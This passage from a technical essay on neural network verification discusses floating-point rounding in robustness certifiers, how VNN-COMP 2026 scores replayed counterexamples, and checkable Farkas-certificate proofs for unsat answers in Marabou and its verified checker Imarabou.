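The error terms come from a classical bound on sums of products. In the absence of overflow, and apart from a minute term for numbers close to zero, the error in a sum of n products is at most

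[(1 + u)ⁿ − 1] · (the sum of the products' absolute values),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. This holds for every order of addition, which removes the need to examine millions of groupings one by one. For 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, with n = 3, it allows an error of about 36. The possible outputs 0 and 1 are both well within 36 of the exact value. But the bound is also 36 times the actual error, so a certifier that relies on it will reject some images that are perfectly safe.

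Murray reduces this loss by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the 32-bit values differ from the 64-bit ones. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the certifier approves. EMNIST consists of handwritten letters and digits. For comparison, the last two columns give results for GPUPoly, a part of the verifier ERAN that also accounts for floating-point error.

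| Dataset | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

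The two tools allow different kinds of change to the image, so each tool's 32-bit results are best compared with its own results in exact arithmetic. Murray's method loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where the allowance for rounding removes more than half the certificates for correctly classified images, though using the measurements restores many of them. GPUPoly loses nearly all its certificates on four of the five networks. With 64-bit execution neither tool loses any certificates, and with 16-bit execution neither certifies any images. The 16-bit result is discouraging because rounding errors are largest in 16-bit formats.

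Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate from his earlier experiments. It approved nothing on the manipulated networks at the usual limits, which protects users from false certificates but makes the certifier useless in those cases. The theory behind it has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies the theory does not. The evaluation covers only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory does not yet cover fused operations or specialised hardware. Murray ran the networks in the numerical library numpy instead of TensorFlow because TensorFlow replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero, which the main theory does not allow for.

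### What a replayed counterexample establishes

A counterexample that passes the exact check in VNN-COMP 2026 shows that the input is allowed and that the reference runtime computed a forbidden output on one particular machine. The organisers treat this as the truth about the instance.

There is a good case for doing so, because the user of a network depends on what the program outputs, and a forbidden output is a real failure on that machine whatever exact arithmetic would give. Both sides of a dispute can also repeat a replay. Since ONNX has no formal semantics, any other definition of the correct output would be just as open to challenge. For most counterexamples, the choice of definition doesn't change the result. On the original toy network, x = 1 exceeds the threshold 0.9 by 0.1, more than a million times the relative rounding error of a 32-bit operation.

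The objection to replay is that the verdict on inputs close to the boundary depends on the implementation, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge. Jia and Rinard's experiment with five convolution routines shows how much the choice of implementation can matter, even within one library. Because the replay runs on the machine type that each team chose, two teams could in principle submit the same borderline input and receive different rulings.

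The 2026 tolerance rule protects a sat answer when rounding hides a small violation, but not an unsat answer when rounding creates one. In the second case, the counterexample passes the exact check, and a verifier that correctly proved its answer for the exact network loses 150 points. Whether this penalty is unfair depends on whether the specification declares 32-bit or real numbers.

A replay can also miss a violation that occurs only on other hardware. The networks of Szász and colleagues could behave correctly in the reference runtime and fail on the customer's hardware. No counterexample would then pass the check, even though the deployed system is unsafe.

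Replaying counterexamples in the reference runtime is a reasonable way to score a competition. Someone who wants to use the result as a permanent label, or as evidence against a verifier, should also compare the size of the violation with a bound on the rounding error. If the violation is larger than the bound, the input is also a counterexample in exact arithmetic, and in every execution whose own rounding error is too small to cancel the violation. If it is smaller, the label should include the runtime, its version and the machine. Repeating the replay in 64-bit arithmetic is a quick first test. For the toy network with the detour through 100,000,000, the 32-bit replay of x = 1 gives 0 and the 64-bit replay gives 1, so a result at one precision should not be assumed to hold at the other.

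## Checkable proofs for the answer "no counterexample exists"

Running the network once is enough to test a counterexample, but no number of runs can confirm an unsat answer, the claim that no counterexample exists. To make that answer checkable, a verifier can write out its proof in steps simple enough for a much smaller program to check. The program can be smaller because it doesn't have to find the proof, which is the hard part and the source of most of the verifier's complexity.

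Proofs that no counterexample exists can be very long. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that the verification problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with simple properties. A sat answer always has short evidence, the counterexample. If every unsat answer had a proof of length polynomial in the problem's size, NP would equal coNP. Whether they are equal is an open question, but most computer scientists expect that they are not.

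### Adding constraints until they contradict each other

Suppose we want to prove that the output of the toy network never reaches 1.1. A counterexample would have to satisfy all four of these constraints:

- y = h₁ + h₂
- h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5
- h₂ ≤ −0.5x + 0.5
- y ≥ 1.1

Adding the second and third constraints gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. The left side equals y by the first constraint, so y ≤ 1. Combining this with the last constraint gives 1.1 ≤ 1, which is false, so no counterexample exists.

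The evidence for this last part of the argument is a list of multipliers, one per constraint. In this example, they are all 1. If the output were 2h₁ + 2h₂ and the threshold 2.1, the two upper lines would each need a multiplier of 2. The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms that the variables cancel and leave a false statement about constants. It also confirms that no inequality has a negative multiplier, because that would reverse the inequality's direction.

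Such a list is a Farkas certificate. By Farkas' lemma, every finite set of linear constraints has either a solution or a certificate, never both. For example, if we ask whether y can reach 0.9, the same sum gives 0.9 ≤ 1, which is true. No other multipliers will produce a contradiction, because x = 1, h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and y = 1 satisfy all the constraints.

A checker can verify the multipliers using only multiplication and addition, although finding them takes a linear programming solver. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), checking time grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. A checker that computes in exact fractions doesn't depend on the solver's numerical tolerances.

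Solvers for logical formulas similarly produce proofs that a separate program checks. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes the LRAT proof format, in which each step lists the earlier statements it relies on. For example, a step might conclude x from "x or y" and "x or not y". The checker never has to search for these statements, so it is small enough for researchers to verify.

### A bad proof of a true statement

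The two upper lines in the toy proof aren't part of the network or the specification, so the checker has to confirm them too, which it can do by recomputing them from the input limits. With l = −1 and u = 1, the rule for an unstable ReLU gives 0.5z + 0.5, which matches both lines.

The faulty verifier that drops the constant terms would submit h₁ ≤ 0.5x and h₂ ≤ −0.5x. With the same multipliers, these inequalities also add up correctly to a contradiction, 1.1 ≤ 0. But the checker rejects the proof at the line h₁ ≤ 0.5x, because the rule allows h₁ to be as high as 0.5x + 0.5.

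The proof exposes the fault, which no counterexample could have done because the verifier's answer was right. A checker that tested only the addition would have missed the fault, so a proof is useful only if every constraint in it either comes from the problem or has its own justification.

A rejected proof leaves the instance undecided until the verifier's developers repair the proof or someone finds a counterexample. The unsat answer may still be correct, just as a real counterexample may exist even when the witness a verifier supplies is invalid.

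### How Marabou records a proof

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and knew of no other neural network verifier that offered it at the time. Marabou treats the network as a set of linear constraints plus its ReLUs. It runs the simplex algorithm, a standard linear programming method, on the linear part and splits on a ReLU when that isn't enough. The proof is a tree that follows these splits, with a Farkas certificate at the end of each branch.

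On the toy network, Marabou could prove that y never reaches 1.1 with one split on h₁:

1. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x. The value entering h₂ is −x, which is at most 0, so h₂ is at most 0. Combining h₁ = x with y = h₁ + h₂ gives x + h₂ − y = 0. But the left side is at most 1 + 0 − 1.1 = −0.1.
2. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0. The value entering h₂ is at most 1, so h₂ is at most 1. The equation h₁ + h₂ − y = 0 can't hold, because the left side is at most 0 + 1 − 1.1 = −0.1.

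For each branch, Marabou stores multipliers for the equations only. The checker multiplies the equations by these numbers and adds them up, then replaces each variable with its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and its lower limit if it is negative. If the total is below zero, the branch contains no counterexample.

The step from "−x is at most 0" to "h₂ is at most 0" relies on the ReLU, so linear multipliers can't justify it. Marabou records the step as a lemma with two parts: the multipliers that prove the first bound, and the name of the rule that derives the second bound from the first. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

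Marabou may tighten its bounds thousands of times in one run, and many of the new bounds aren't used in the final contradiction. Storing a separate proof for each would waste a lot of memory, so Isac and colleagues store one set of multipliers for each variable's current upper bound and one for its current lower bound. When Marabou tightens a bound by linear reasoning, it combines the multipliers for the bounds it used and overwrites the old set with the result. The memory for these multipliers therefore doesn't grow with the number of tightenings, although the ReLU lemmas still accumulate.

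The checker first confirms that the root of the tree is the right problem. At every split, it confirms that the two branches are the active and inactive cases of a ReLU in the network. If a bug made the verifier lose the negative half of the toy problem, the checker would reject the tree because it would lack a branch.

### The first results

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 problems from the ACAS Xu family of aircraft networks. Marabou answered unsat on 113 of them, and its proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The check failed on 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. A proof is complete only if every leaf passes, so these failures left 16 of the 113 answers without a complete proof.

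The researchers gave each of the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver that is less prone to arithmetic errors. It confirmed in under 20 seconds per leaf that none contained a counterexample. Marabou's answers were therefore correct even though its multipliers were wrong, probably because of rounding. The repaired results also depend on cvc5 being correct, unless cvc5 supplies its own proof, which could be added to Marabou's tree.

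Recording the proofs increased the running time by an average of 5.7 percent, and checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the problems. The true slowdown may be larger, because the researchers had to turn off several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, and the figure apparently doesn't include the speed lost by doing so. Marabou also simplified each problem before it began recording, so the proofs don't cover errors in that step.

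### Making the proofs smaller

Memory was a more serious obstacle than time. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original method, run with 16 GB of memory, ran out on 57 of the same 180 ACAS Xu problems.

Their remedy is to delete lemmas that the proof doesn't need. Each time Marabou closes a branch, it works backwards from the contradiction and marks the lemmas that contributed to it. It can delete the unmarked ones once it has finished the part of the tree where they apply.

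Some of the marked lemmas are also unnecessary, because the contradiction holds without them. Suppose we ask whether the toy network can reach 2.1. In the branch with x ≥ 0, the total is 1 + 0 − 2.1 = −1.1. Replacing the lemma h₂ ≤ 0 with the weaker bound h₂ ≤ 1 raises the total to 1 + 1 − 2.1 = −0.1, which is still negative, so we can drop the lemma. With a threshold of 1.1, the same replacement would raise the total to 0.9, so we would have to keep it.

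The table shows averages per problem for the version that minimises each step of the proof separately. The size is the number of sets of multipliers, counting both lemmas and leaves.

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Checking before (seconds) | Checking after (seconds) | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 | 7.8 | +10.7% |
| cersyve | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 | 2.6 | +6.9% |
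| CORA (part) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633.5 | 266.2 | +23.9% |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −1.9% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +5.4% |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 1.0 | +1.7% |

Deleting the unmarked lemmas accounts for most of the reduction on all six benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, this step alone eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of proven unsat answers from 82 to 107, but 29 problems reached the five-hour time limit instead.

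The networks in these tests are small for the field. The largest, from the CORA benchmark, has seven layers of 250 ReLUs. The researchers state that they included every VNN-COMP benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scales reasonably well, and none of these contains a large image classifier or a vision transformer. The method also requires piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, whereas transformers usually contain smooth ones. The method would therefore probably not have prevented Marabou's unsound answers on the transformer benchmark in 2023.

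### Checking the checker

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's proof checker is part of Marabou itself. The checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could have its own bugs or rounding errors. If it shares code with the verifier, the same bug could affect both.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a second checker, Imarabou, written in the language of the theorem prover Imandra. In this language, programmers can prove theorems about the same code they run. Imandra also computes with exact numbers of any length, so the check has no rounding errors.

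Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that a Farkas certificate accepted by the checker rules out a solution. They also proved that the two cases of a ReLU split cover every possibility and that each of Marabou's eight rules for ReLU lemmas is valid. They have not yet combined these results into a theorem that the whole program accepts proofs only for unsat problems. An error in the code that connects the verified parts could still cause the checker to accept an invalid proof.

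Exact arithmetic and verified code made Imarabou much slower than Marabou's native checker. On 90 unsat problems from robot navigation, both checkers accepted every proof, but the native checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof on average and Imarabou about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Marabou needed only about 0.92 seconds to solve a problem and produce the proof.

Desmartin and colleagues believe much of the difference in speed comes from data structures that make the code easy to verify but slow to run. If they are right, better engineering could narrow the gap. For now, a sensible compromise would be to run the native checker on every proof and Imarabou on the few most important ones.

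### Proofs from other kinds of verifier

Most leading verifiers use bound propagation instead of Marabou's simplex method. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a proof format that any solver could use. Each propagation step produces a certificate in exact fractions, and the certificates combine as the verifier refines the problem. For the toy network, one certificate would justify h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, another would justify the line for h₂, and a third would give the multipliers that lead to the contradiction 1.1 ≤ 1. The paper illustrates the format with worked examples.

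NeuralSAT adopts the architecture of modern logic solvers, which track the decisions that lead to each contradiction. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes this design and discusses proof generation and unsat cores, which are subsets of the constraints that already contradict each other. A core can help a user understand why a property holds, but it only identifies the constraints responsible, so a checker would still have to find out why they conflict.

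NeuralSAT would also need to justify the bounds it uses, not just its splits. The average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA corrupted the bounds themselves. A proof that listed every split correctly but relied on the library's bounds without justifying them would pass the check and still be wrong.

Verifiers for large networks often use abstraction, replacing the network with a simpler one that is easier to analyse. Proof-producing verifiers did not support abstraction when Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) wrote *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. Their framework requires one proof that the simpler network has the property, and another that if the simpler network has the property, the original does too.

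To prove that the toy network never reaches 2.1, we could replace both hidden neurons with the constant 1, so that the simpler network always outputs 2. We would then need two proofs. The first must show that 2 is less than 2.1, and the second that h₁ and h₂ never exceed 1, so that the original output is never higher than the simpler network's. If a bug made the verifier replace h₂ with 0.5, the simpler network would output 1.5 and the first proof would still be valid, but the checker would find the error in the second.

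Existing tools such as Marabou can produce the first proof. Elboher and colleagues propose what they believe is the first method for producing the second, though they describe the work as preliminary. If the approach scales, it could extend checkable proofs to networks too large for Marabou to handle directly.

### Proving the verifier correct instead

The verifier has to produce a new proof for every answer. Proving once that the verifier never makes a mistake would avoid this repetition, but mature verifiers are very large programs optimised for speed. Desmartin and colleagues consider direct verification of Marabou close to infeasible. They also knew of no fully verified SMT solver like cvc5, even though SMT solving is a much older field than neural network verification.

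Researchers have had more success proving that parts of verifiers are sound. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, for example, covers the bounding rules, but the proofs don't extend to the code that applies those rules.

Another option is to use a method simple enough that its whole implementation can be proved correct. Tobler and colleagues did this for the certifier that Murray later attacked with rounding errors. According to Murray, the certifier takes milliseconds to test each image once it has bounded the network's sensitivity. Calculating that bound in exact fractions is much slower, prohibitively so for large networks.

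Users of a verified certifier don't have to store or check a proof for each answer. But the method is cruder than branch and bound and leaves some robust images uncertified, and any change to the code can require a new correctness proof. Developers can make a proof-producing verifier as complicated as they like and add heuristics without proving anything about them, as long as the verifier can still output its conclusions in a form that the checker accepts.

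It also doesn't matter who or what produced the proof. Murray used generative AI to help develop his own floating-point theory, including the formal proofs, which the theorem prover Rocq checked. He audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements, since Rocq cannot check whether these express the intended mathematics.

### What a valid proof leaves open

If the verifier misreads the specification, it can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. The checker can detect this only if it reads the original files itself, preferably with a different parser.

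Alternatives in a specification carry a similar risk, and Troxell and colleagues found a bug there. For the CORA benchmark, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues split each robustness problem into nine, one for each digit that the network might wrongly predict. A complete proof of robustness must also show that none of the nine is missing.

Users also have to trust the checker and the software and hardware it runs on, which for Imarabou includes the Imandra prover. Imandra is still a large amount of code, but many other projects use it, so its bugs are more likely to be found than those of a specialised verifier.

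Finally, most of these proofs are about a network that computes with real numbers. A Farkas certificate and a 32-bit counterexample to the same property could therefore both pass their checks for the toy network with the detour through 100,000,000.

A Farkas certificate can allow for rounding if its constraints do. In the original toy proof, we could replace y = h₁ + h₂ with

y ≤ h₁ + h₂ + δ,

where δ is a proven limit on the rounding error in the output. The same multipliers now give 1.1 ≤ 1 + δ, which is a contradiction as long as δ is less than 0.1. For the network with the detour, δ would have to be so large that the contradiction would disappear, as it should. The hard part is proving a limit that is small enough to be useful, and this is what Murray's error bounds do for his own certifier.

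### Proofs as a competition rule

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), which compares verifiers for ordinary programs, uses witnesses for both definite answers. If a tool reports a violation, it describes a path to the error. If it reports that the program is correct, it can supply a correctness witness, which typically contains invariants (facts that hold every time the program reaches a certain point). Separate programs called validators then try to confirm the result.

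A correctness witness is usually less complete than a Farkas proof. It gives the validator intermediate facts, but the validator may still have to prove that they hold and that they imply the property. This makes witnesses easier to produce, but the validator can itself be a complicated verifier and may run out of time on a correct witness.

VNN-COMP 2026 asked for evidence only with sat answers. If it also required proofs for unsat answers, tools could no longer benefit from guessing unsat, and the organisers could reject a faulty proof even if nobody had found a counterexample. SobolBox bases its unsat answers on a search, so it would have no proof to submit.

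A general requirement for proofs would be premature, because it would favour tools that can produce proofs over tools that can handle large networks. Marabou was not among the 13 verifiers that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, and its proofs don't yet extend to networks like VGGNet16. The organisers could start by awarding extra points for checked proofs on benchmarks with small networks. safeNLP is a good candidate, since SobolBox appears to have given hundreds of false unsat answers on it in 2025. Marabou's native checker took about one second on average to check each minimised proof on that benchmark.
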